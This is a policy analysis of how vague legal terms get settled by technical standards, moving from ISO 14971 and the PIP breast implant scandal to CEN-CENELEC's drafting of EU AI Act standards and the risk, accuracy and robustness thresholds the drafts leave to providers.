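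Outsourced Pharma (2020), a trade publication, carried a complaint that the medical device regulations do not explain what a benefit-risk ratio is or how to reach the required reduction. The legislature had used this ratio to define a disputed term, although nobody could measure the ratio reliably. ISO had acknowledged in 2007 that there was no standardised way to estimate benefit.

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 changed more of the process than the 2012 European edition had. It defined "benefit" and "state of the art", and required manufacturers to judge the overall residual risk in relation to the device's benefits. It also moved several annexes into separate guidance, including the one that discussed ALARP. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) says that annex had caused much of the mismatch with the directive. A company's policy can now follow ALARP or the EU's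 "as far as possible", depending on the law where it sells the device.

A 2021 European amendment added new Z annexes linking the standard to the new EU regulations but did not change the technical content, according to BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended*. The Commission then cited the amended standard in the Official Journal.

Experts disagree about whether this ended the dispute. Van Vroonhoven maintains that no content deviations remain between the standard and the regulations. According to BSI, Van Vroonhoven works for the manufacturer Philips and convenes the joint group responsible for the standard. *Risk Management for MDR*, published by the consultancy NAMSA, argues that most of the requirements behind the 2012 deviations still apply. For example, ISO's guidance still lets a company set a policy of ending risk reduction once a risk is negligible.

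Both can be right. The standard no longer conflicts with the law, because it requires companies to take the law into account when they set their criteria. But a company can follow every step and still choose criteria that are too lax for the regulation. The dispute clarified manufacturers' duty to keep reducing risk, but it didn't produce a number that an auditor could use to reject Cedar's boundary.

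### The PIP breast implants

An auditor's own duties can also be unclear, as a scandal over breast implants showed. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold implants to several hundred thousand women worldwide. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had approved its quality system. In March 2010, after reports of unusually frequent ruptures, French inspectors discovered that PIP was filling implants with industrial silicone gel instead of the approved medical gel. The Commission's scientific advisers later confirmed that the implants ruptured more often than others, but found no convincing evidence that intact ones should be removed as a precaution.

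The 1993 directive required notified bodies to carry out "appropriate inspections" periodically but did not define "appropriate". It added that they "may" pay unannounced visits. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone. In Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies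 exist to protect patients, but that national law governs when they must pay damages.

National courts reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in 2017 because nothing had given TÜV Rheinland reason to suspect PIP. In 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

Fraud was the main cause of the scandal, and a precise duty to inspect would not have changed the willingness of PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to deceive. PIP knew which silicone it was supposed to use, and no undefined term allowed it to use another. Mas admitted to investigators that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from TÜV Rheinland, and a French court sentenced him to four years in prison.

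But the unclear duties probably helped PIP's fraud last as long as it did. A company that knows when auditors are coming can hide drums of silicone more easily than it can hide its purchases. If each implant holds 300 grams of gel, 100,000 implants need 30 tonnes. A company that made that many but bought only 10 tonnes of approved gel would have to explain where the rest came from. PIP might have forged its invoices too, so nobody can say how much sooner a check of its purchase records would have exposed the fraud.

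The EU made notified bodies' duties more specific before the Schmitt judgment. In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years, and advised auditors to compare purchases of important raw materials with the number of finished products. The 2017 regulation made unannounced audits compulsory, but set the minimum at only one every five years. According to the Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland did not break the law by announcing its visits, but a notified body that never makes an unannounced audit now plainly does.

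### Do notified bodies judge alike?

Manufacturers choose their notified body and pay its fees, so a lenient one could attract business. Giving the same risk file to several notified bodies and comparing the results would show how much their judgements vary, but no published study appears to have done this.

There is some weaker evidence. The 2014 working group reported "diverging interpretations" of the Z annexes among manufacturers, notified bodies and authorities, but it did not measure the differences. In 2012 reporters from the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a metal hip implant similar in design to one already withdrawn for safety reasons. At least one notified body indicated that it was willing to approve the implant, but the reporters made too few approaches to establish how common such willingness was.

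The 2017 regulation required every notified body to apply for designation again, and teams of national and EU experts now assess the applicants. This should remove the weakest bodies, but it is less likely to make the rest agree on whether a risk of 2 in 100,000 is acceptable, because the experts have no common threshold either.

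## How the EU AI Act standards were drafted

The AI Act works much like EU medical device law. Harmonised standards are meant to fill in the duties that apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. In June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write AI standards. The EU did not adopt the Act until June 2024, so the committee spent its first three years working towards a law whose wording could still change.

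Much of what the public knows about JTC 21 comes from the European Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission was defending its own oversight, so the reply is more reliable about what officials did than about how well their oversight worked.

### Two requests for standards

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI Act standards on 22 May 2023, with a deadline of the end of April 2025. The request covered ten subjects: risk management, the quality of datasets, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

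The standards were supposed to help minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from September 2025, pointed out that this obliged the committee to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. A bias test, for example, requires somebody to decide how large a gap between men and women counts as unfair. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes rulings by Dutch and French equality bodies that Facebook's algorithm discriminated in how it delivered job adverts. Both bodies could look at evidence of who had seen the adverts, whereas JTC 21 has to write a test for systems that nobody has built yet.

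The 2023 request referred to the proposed Act, so the Commission had to update it once the Act became law. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Decision on amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), circulated early that year, would only have amended the 2023 request, but the final version repealed and replaced it. The new request is specifically about high-risk systems, and the Commission says in a reply that it covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act. The omission of Article 9, on risk management, is probably a slip, because elsewhere in the same reply the Commission counts the risk management standard among the main ones it requested.

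The request also requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on their progress and on how they have secured "appropriate representation and effective participation" for small firms and civil society. The Commission did not define "appropriate" or say what share of seats would qualify.

### What the Commission's reviewers found

In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, the Commission reviewed every draft that JTC 21 had produced. About a dozen officials took part, from its digital department and the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. The Commission wanted to find problems early. For other laws it has often relied on outside consultants to assess standards, and it says that under that system problems commonly came to light only when a standard was ready for citation.

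The reviewers found problems with the "level of granularity of technical requirements", with how the standards fitted together, and with their structure and scope. Given the criteria the reviewers were using, the problem with granularity was probably that the drafts had too little detail rather than too much.

Those criteria came from a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the outside consultants. Under the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible, so that a company can show in an objectively verifiable way that it meets the legal requirements. It should avoid interpreting the law or repeating it unsuitably. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

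Each criterion is sensible, but together they can leave a committee few ways to word a clause. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". A committee might write any of the following three clauses in response.

| Possible clause | How it fares against the checklist |
|---|---|
| "The system shall have an appropriate level of accuracy." | Repeats the law and leaves the level to the company |
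| "The system shall give the correct answer in at least 95% of cases." | Verifiable if the standard names a test, but arguably interprets the law |
| "The provider shall measure accuracy by method M on at least 1,000 cases and state the result." | Reproducible, with no legal interpretation, but sets no minimum |

The third clause looks safest for the committee. A system that is right 97% of the time and one that is right 70% of the time would both conform to it, provided their makers stated the results honestly. The clause would still be useful, since buyers could compare the two systems and a regulator could ask why 70% was appropriate, but the regulator would have to set the threshold.

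The ban on interpreting the law cannot be absolute, because then no standard could contain a limit. The Commission had cited the crushed-rock standard in the *James Elliott* case, which set maximum values for sulphur. Limits are harder to set for AI because an acceptable error rate depends heavily on what the system is for. JTC 21's main standards apply across sectors, so the committee, which was already late, would need many limits instead of one.

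The checklist also fits some parts of the AI Act badly. Article 17 requires providers (companies that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and sell it under their own name) to run a quality management system, with written procedures for matters such as design, testing and complaints. A standard on that subject consists mostly of requirements for the company, which the checklist discourages. The Commission cited such a standard anyway in October 2026, so it evidently doesn't apply every criterion literally.

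Committee members learned from the review where the Commission saw gaps. If a published standard still contains a vague term that the reviewers flagged, the members did not leave it in by oversight. They may still have had an innocent reason for keeping it, such as being unable to think of a workable test.

### Why the international standard was not enough

The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard that ISO and IEC published in 2023, and ruled it unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" in how the standard and the Act understand risk, and in the purposes of their management systems. Adopting the standard could have saved JTC 21 time, and companies already certified to it would have liked their certificates to count under Article 17.

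ISO's management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice means uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. These definitions can lead to different decisions about the same system.

Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications, and a fault makes it wrongly reject 200 qualified people a year. Only one in a hundred of them finds out and complains, and each complaint costs the company €5,000. The fault therefore costs it €10,000 a year, while repairing it would cost €100,000. If the company considers only its own finances, it can reasonably record the fault as a small risk and leave it alone. Under the Act's definition of risk, the company has to start from the 200 people who lost a chance of a job, and the low rate of complaints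 is irrelevant.

ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems affect individuals and society, and a company could make protecting applicants one of its objectives. But the standard would leave that decision to the company, a choice the Act doesn't give providers.

The Commission's stated reasons had nothing to do with loose wording, but the ruling showed JTC 21 that the Commission was willing to reject a standard before it reached the Official Journal. The ruling also forced the committee to write a new standard when it was already short of time.

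### A shortcut to publication

By autumn 2025, the first deadline had passed, no AI Act standard had reached public enquiry, and most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission was urging CEN and CENELEC to fix the delays. As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own technical rules, called "common specifications", which give the same presumption of conformity as the standards. But in February 2026 it said that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance to fill the gaps instead. JTC 21 was therefore under pressure to finish, but faced little immediate threat that the Commission would write the rules itself.

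At a joint meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the boards that supervise technical work at CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional procedure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that had been writing those drafts would then receive them "for information and final comments" before the normal public enquiry. If the enquiry vote was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and publish. They would deal with any enquiry comments in the next version of the standard, which JTC 21 would begin preparing straight after publication.

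The ordinary rules also let CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, but only after the committee has considered the comments and accepted no technical changes. Here the plan was to skip the vote and leave the comments for later, regardless of their content.

The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, which was still after the duties were due to start.

Experts who had spent years co-writing these drafts had obvious grounds to object, because the procedure left them able only to comment. CEN and CENELEC responded by stressing that the enquiry would stay open to everyone and that the measure was temporary. They also took the decision "in consultation with" the European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and environmental groups. In their statement, they did not say whether those organisations agreed. The public cannot read the committee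 minutes, where any objections from members would be recorded.

Speed could have made the standards either less or more precise. A small group has fewer members to satisfy, and in the models of divided committees, precise text is hard to agree on because it has to satisfy rivals. A few competent drafters who trust each other could settle on a threshold that a working group of fifty would argue about for a year. They can also write more consistently, which matters because the Commission had complained about how the drafts fitted together.

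But without that round of revision, the standard is likely to be less precise. Suppose a draft requires a system to detect faults "reliably", and during the enquiry the Dutch standards body suggests a good test with a 99% threshold. Under the ordinary procedure, the committee could add the test and hold a formal vote on the revised text. Under the shortcut, the test has to wait for the second edition. Until then, companies could rely on the vaguer wording, and they would have the presumption of conformity if the Commission cited the standard.

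The shortcut also gives drafters a reason to be cautious from the start. In the ordinary procedure, a committee can send an ambitious threshold to enquiry and relax it afterwards if too many countries object. If the first vote is also the last, a negative result delays the standard by months, so a cautious group will soften the threshold beforehand. The strength of this effect depends on how much the group fears a negative vote, and it may not fear one much, since a text can pass in CEN despite considerable opposition.

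### The first standard, and a later deadline

EN 18286, on quality management systems, was the first AI Act standard to be finished. Its public enquiry, the first for any of these standards, began on 30 October 2025, according to a copy of the Commission's standardisation page on Longterm Wiki. A catalogue entry for the standard (CEN, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026) records that a vote on formal approval closed on 11 June 2026. So EN 18286 seems to have had the formal vote that the October decision allowed other drafts to skip, perhaps because the committee wanted to change the text after the enquiry.

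Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October, so providers of high-risk systems who follow it can now claim the presumption of conformity, but only for the legal requirements it covers.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard sets requirements and gives guidance for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the consumer organisation ANEC contributed from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, and that the standard turns legal requirements into practical processes "which can be verified".

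If a provider follows only EN 18286, an assessor can check that the provider has a procedure for testing accuracy, that staff follow it and that they keep records. EN 18286 leaves the required level of accuracy to the other standards. This management standard unsurprisingly came first, since the committee could finish it without deciding how much bias or error is too much.

Those decisions belong to drafts that were still unfinished in early December 2026. One of them, prEN 18283 on bias, opened for public comment in October, according to Napolitano. ("prEN" marks a draft European standard.) EN 18286 took almost a year to get from the start of its enquiry to citation. If prEN 18283 moves at the same speed, the Commission will cite it in autumn 2027. The shortcut could save part of the roughly 20 weeks that EN 18286 spent between the end of a normal twelve-week enquiry and the end of its formal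 vote.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the EU's Digital Omnibus package, amended the AI Act and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The delay in preparing standards was one of the stated reasons. For uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027. The new regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of the original dates.

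Lawmakers later removed the emergency behind the October 2025 shortcut by postponing the committee's most urgent deadline by 16 months. Lack of time is therefore a weaker excuse for loose wording in drafts that were still open in July 2026, though still a partial one. If prEN 18283 follows the EN 18286 timetable, it will reach the Official Journal only a month or two before the law applies in December 2027, and providers need it well before then. If the committee argued over a fairness threshold for another six months, the standard would come out after the law applied.

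During the postponement, people apply for jobs and loans without the Act's protections for high-risk systems. That is one drawback of giving JTC 21 more time to write more precise standards.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying in Brussels, says that large technology companies are overrepresented in JTC 21. According to its January 2025 report, about 55% of the committee's some 140 members came from companies or consultancies. The Commission responds that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts, citing a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025.

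Both majorities could be real, depending on how consultants are counted. In a committee of 100 experts, 40 might work for companies, 20 be self-employed consultants, and 40 come from universities, authorities and campaign groups. The committee is 60% independent of industry if the consultants describe themselves as independent, but 60% corporate if a campaign group counts them with the companies that hire them. This is one reason Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

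The two counts may also cover different people, since the questionnaire asked about the working groups and depended on who answered. Outsiders cannot easily check the questionnaire results, because they are on an online platform that requires a login. The Commission says it holds no official statistics on the question, and that the only affiliation the platform shows for an expert is the national standards body that appointed them.

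Counting participants would not show who has influence. In the ISO group that Ingvarson observed, a small minority made most of the contributions. Large companies can pay someone to attend every meeting for years, while other organisations struggle to. The Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process are among the main obstacles for the four European organisations that the EU funds to represent wider interests. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. This money has to cover their work on all standards, from toys to lifts. ECOS seems only to monitor the work on AI standards.

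Some of the smaller participants do hold important positions. Small Business Standards provides the convenor, or chair, of the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. Because the convenor controls the agenda, this post may carry more influence than several ordinary seats. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, and ANEC has experts in every working group. Small firms have their own stake in how precise the standards are. A detailed standard can save them money on legal advice, but a demanding one can cost them more than it costs a large competitor.

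The Commission argues that industry should play a central role because the work needs technical expertise and because companies are the main users of the standards. The need for expertise is a good reason, but being the main users is a weaker one, because the companies that will rely on the presumption of conformity also gain if its conditions are easy to meet.

Neither count covers the national committees, which also matter because they help decide how each country votes. A company with offices in ten member states could take part in ten of these committees, while a charity with one office could take part in only one.

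### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that because harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice had held, the Commission should make sure people can see who writes them. It asked for rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, including public minutes, published affiliations and a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

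One of her questions was about the Commission's statement to the campaigners that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". She found this hard to reconcile with recent judgments, which require the Commission to monitor the work in detail. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They attend meetings and explain the law, but do not draft or vote.

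The Commission conceded less on transparency. It said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It had also told the campaigners that its digital department did not receive the committee's agendas and minutes "directly" and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. But it said in the same reply that five officials in the AI Office unit, and a few colleagues elsewhere, have access to the committee's folders on the standards bodies' platform. If those folders contain the minutes, Commission officials can read them, even though the Commission does not consider itself to hold them.

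The Commission also rejected the comparison with expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and the Commission pointed out that this rule would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a fair objection to copying all the rules, but not to publishing names, employers and clients, which would exclude nobody. About publication, the Commission said only that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

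In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts at inclusiveness. She still wanted to know what legal means the Commission had to make the standards bodies more open. She noted that the Court had ruled on access to finished standards, but had not decided whether an overriding public interest might justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission had treated the judgment as though it had decided against disclosure.

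The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the summary in her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and was working to increase civil society participation, and the standards went through "meaningful substantive review" before approval. She still stressed the importance of transparency in designing any measure that will play a key role in implementing EU law, and suggested ways for the Commission to encourage it. Her office announced the decision two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

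Campaigners and the Commission can both find support in the Ombudsman's decision. But an Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and here the Ombudsman asked the Commission to encourage two private organisations under whose rules working documents should stay inside the standardisation system. The decision also concerns the Commission's conduct, and doesn't assess whether the standards are precise enough or whether companies had too much say in their wording.

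### What outsiders can know about intent

The best sign that a committee left a term open on purpose is that it removed precise text someone had proposed. Almost no record of such changes is public for JTC 21, and no public document appears to name an AI Act clause for which a working group considered a specific threshold and then dropped it. ETSI's patent policy is much better documented, because members formally approved the more precise text before abandoning it, and participants later discussed the episode.

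Participants in JTC 21 now have less freedom to disclose who took which position. The code of conduct that CEN and CENELEC present at the start of each meeting tells experts who use information that is not in the official minutes not to reveal who said it or whom that person works for. An expert who wanted to report that a rival had blocked a threshold would have to omit the rival's name and employer, so readers would not learn why the rival objected.

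The committee publishes more than most. It has a website, and by early 2026 its task group on inclusiveness had helped produce ten issues of a newsletter with around 500 subscribers. The November issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) covered a Commission consultation on reporting serious incidents and the extension of a forum on standards policy. News like this helps people take part, but it can't show how a particular clause got its wording.

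Outsiders can still compare an enquiry draft with the finished standard. For example, the Greek standards body posted the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18286*, 2025) on its website for comment, so anyone who buys the published standard can check whether a number or a test was removed.

If a draft takes the shortcut and CEN and CENELEC publish the enquiry text without technical changes, even this evidence is unavailable until the second edition, because there is no later text to compare with the enquiry draft.

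The Commission's comments from February 2025 could fill part of the gap. They were written before the drafting group took over and presumably identify the clauses that officials found too general. The Ombudsman asked to inspect the results of that review. If the Commission published the comments, readers could see which of the criticised clauses the committee had tightened in the final standard. They would still not know why the committee had left the others unchanged, but they could ask the drafters.

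## What the AI Act standards leave to the provider

The most important decisions that the AI Act and JTC 21's draft standards leave to the provider are how much risk is acceptable, how accurate a system has to be, and how well it has to cope with unusual conditions. Outsiders can identify such decisions by comparing the Act with the drafts, but they may never learn why JTC 21 left a particular term undefined.

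### Acceptable risk

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". The phrase does not specify who judges. The draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, assigns that judgement to the provider. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version of the draft that went to public enquiry in May, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

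The approach comes from ISO 14971, the medical device standard, but the draft covers more kinds of harm. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a companion draft on logging, reproduces the definition of harm, which includes "interference with fundamental rights", whether or not the person affected is aware of it. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects a qualified applicant can therefore harm them even if they never find out.

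The draft makes a provider's management responsible for a policy on setting risk criteria. About four pages cover the criteria themselves, with one process for individual risks and another for the overall risk. Providers will have to state in writing how much risk they are willing to impose on people, even if they have never considered the question before. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that providers must consider how autonomous and adaptive a system is when they identify its risks.

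Objective evidence alone cannot establish that a limit is acceptable. The draft defines such evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". A one-page annex discusses it in relation to the criteria, but the annex is informative, so providers do not have to follow it. Data can support a factual claim, such as that human recruiters wrongly reject 15% of qualified applicants, but deciding whether 15% is acceptable also takes a value judgement. A limit of 15% is just as objective as a limit of 5% if both are clear enough for two people to apply in the same way.

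Many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety, but methods for fundamental rights are lacking, according to Prinzie's *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on StandICT.eu, an EU-funded website for standards experts. If an AI system wrongly denies a student a place on a course, its benefits to other people typically cannot make up for that. Prinzie asked readers to suggest methods. One respondent recommended combining technical, legal and ethical perspectives, and pointed to a document about AI in network management.

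The May 2026 draft has an annex on this problem, including about three pages on setting criteria for interference with rights. This annex is also informative, not binding, so a provider could depart from it and still claim to conform.

### Accuracy

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Commission explains in its request to the standards bodies that accuracy here means the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, rather than the statistical measure called accuracy.

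*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) identifies four choices a provider has to make before it can call a system accurate enough: which metrics to select, how to balance them, how to measure them on representative data and where to set the threshold. Each choice is partly technical and partly a judgement about which errors matter.

The main example is software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. One app's makers claimed 99.8% accuracy. If 2 in every 1,000 people screened have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also right 99.8% of the time, but it misses every cancer. A provider could instead use recall, the share of real melanomas that the system finds, or precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Improving one often makes the other worse, so the provider has to decide how many false alarms to accept to find one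 more cancer.

The threshold also depends on the system's role. Software that replaces a dermatologist should arguably do better than dermatologists, while software that helps a family doctor decide whom to refer might be useful even if it does worse than a dermatologist. Even "as good as a human" is ambiguous, because it could refer to the average doctor or the best one.

No public draft yet shows how JTC 21 will handle these choices. The committee had planned a single standard on accuracy and robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a separate accuracy standard, and DIN gives the same date for a robustness standard. That was eleven days after the Official Journal published the postponement of the high-risk duties, so the committee may have used the extra time to reorganise the work.

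The new accuracy standard will contain requirements and guidance but is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It is therefore unlikely to set a minimum recall for melanoma software. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to focus on procedure and leave the main value judgements to providers and, ultimately, to enforcement agencies.

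Part of the reason may be that too few people know what to write. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, an undated appeal for volunteers, says the drafters were "urgently looking for experts" on both subjects.

### Robustness

Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the Act gives no metrics or thresholds for this. A technical report on neural networks, which CEN and CENELEC adopted from ISO and IEC, describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances. No real system could do that, so the provider has to decide which circumstances its system must handle.

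Tamponi and colleagues break the term into smaller questions. The provider first has to decide what must stay stable. For a filter that keeps harmful videos away from children, this is probably precision, since blocking a few harmless videos is better than showing a harmful one. A shop that uses a system to detect shoplifters might care more about recall. The provider then has to decide what the system must withstand, which could be deliberate attacks or natural changes such as bad lighting or a new group of users. Finally, it has to set a tolerance for how far performance may fall before the system counts as fragile.

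Two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images show how much the answers can vary. Researchers working on kidney cancer attacked their system with six kinds of deliberately altered image, each at three strengths. Researchers working on tuberculosis trained their system on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Both groups compared the same metric before and after the change, but a system's resistance to attack doesn't show whether it works in another country, or vice versa.

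If a standard requires only "appropriate robustness testing", the provider of a hiring tool could satisfy it by testing only for spelling mistakes. The provider could then report excellent robustness without having tested for problems specific to hiring, such as unusual layouts, foreign qualifications and applicants who hide keywords in white text.

### The state of the art

The draft risk standard tells providers to consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when deciding whether a system is suitable for sale. CEN-CENELEC define this as a developed stage of technical capability based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. A note adds that this means currently accepted good practice, not necessarily the latest research.

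The term "state of the art" is usefully open because what it requires can change without a new edition of the standard. If most competent developers start testing hiring tools for hidden keywords, a provider that does not test for them falls behind the state of the art, even if the standard never mentions the problem.

But the term is more useful for methods than for limits. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a general lack of scientific consensus on acceptable thresholds and error rates, and without consensus there is no accepted practice to follow. Accepted practice can also be lax. If every provider tolerates 15% wrongful rejections, a newcomer can describe 15% as normal. And a company can hardly compare its limit with good practice if its competitors keep theirs secret.

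### One hiring tool, two limits

Suppose two companies, Damson and Elm, sell the same hiring tool under their own names, which makes both providers. The tool scores each application and rejects those below a cut-off. Both companies test it on the same 10,000 past applications, of which 2,000 came from qualified people, half of them women. Damson decides that the tool may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, while Elm allows 15%, and each sets its cut-off accordingly.

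| | Damson | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on wrongful rejections | 5% | 15% |
| Qualified applicants rejected | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) |
| Unqualified applicants let through | 2,800 of 8,000 (35%) | 1,200 of 8,000 (15%) |
| Correct decisions overall | 71% | 85.6% |

Elm's version is more accurate in the statistical sense, but it rejects more than twice as many qualified people as Damson's. If 100,000 qualified people a year apply through each version, Elm's rejects 7,000 more.

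Which version is better depends on how much worse it is to reject a qualified person than to let an unqualified one through. If the first error is U times as bad as the second, the total harm is 100U + 2,800 for Damson's version and 240U + 1,200 for Elm's, so Damson's does less harm if U is above about 11.4. An employer that has to interview the extra candidates might put U at 3, and a rejected applicant might put it at 50.

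The choice of metric also affects the comparison between women and men. Suppose Damson's version rejects 4% of qualified men and 6% of qualified women, and Elm's rejects 10% and 14%. Damson has the smaller gap in percentage points, 2 against 4. But at Damson a qualified woman is 1.5 times as likely as a qualified man to be rejected, compared with 1.4 times at Elm. Each company can choose the measure that makes it look fairer.

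Both companies document their reasoning. Damson writes that a wrongly rejected applicant loses a chance at a job and can rarely challenge the decision. Elm cites a survey showing that its customers' own recruiters wrongly reject 15% of qualified applicants, and argues that its tool is therefore no worse than the screening it replaces. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk, so both companies satisfy it if they also follow the required processes.

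### What an assessor could object to

An assessor could still object if Elm had chosen its 15% limit after seeing the 12% result, because Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they defined beforehand. Annex IV requires technical documentation that justifies the metrics and gives the expected accuracy both overall and for relevant groups, so an assessor could also object if Elm had left out the figures for women or if its test data included no older applicants.

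The assessor can also argue about sample size. With 2,000 qualified applicants in the test, the margin of error on Elm's 12% is about 1.4 percentage points. If the test had included 100, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 18%, and Elm could not be confident of meeting its own limit.

Some systems might fail to meet the Act's requirements no matter how lenient the limits their providers set. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk AI agents (systems that plan and act with little human involvement) cannot currently meet those requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

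It would be much harder to object to the 15% limit itself. The assessor could argue that a tool which rejects one in eight qualified people does not have "an appropriate level of accuracy". Elm would reply that it has good evidence about human recruiters and that the standard lets the provider set the level. Damson's stricter limit would help the assessor's case only if the assessor knew about it. A court could also find that the gap between women and men breaks equality law, whatever the standard permits.

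Elm may be able to sell the tool without facing an outside assessor. Recruitment software is high-risk under Annex III of the Act, but under Article 43 providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most uses on that list, including recruitment, credit scoring and education. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million or, for large companies, 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment that the law on those products requires, which often involves a notified body.

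Biometric systems are a special case because their providers need a notified body unless they apply harmonised standards or common specifications in full, in which case they can choose to assess themselves. The standards therefore affect whether anyone outside the company checks these systems before sale, and a vague standard could let the provider's own judgement replace an independent one.

The provider also makes the first decision about whether its system is high-risk. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) asked 78 practitioners at one company with over 100,000 employees to classify AI systems using an online tool. Participants had difficulty with legal definitions and with the scope of the Act, although explanations and examples helped. Small firms without legal departments may find the task even harder.

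### A self-certified emotion detector

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried self-assessment on software that recognises emotions in faces. The software was part of an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They used a questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and covered two of the questionnaire's six subjects, reliability and fairness. The questionnaire is not a harmonised standard, so passing it does not establish compliance with the Act.

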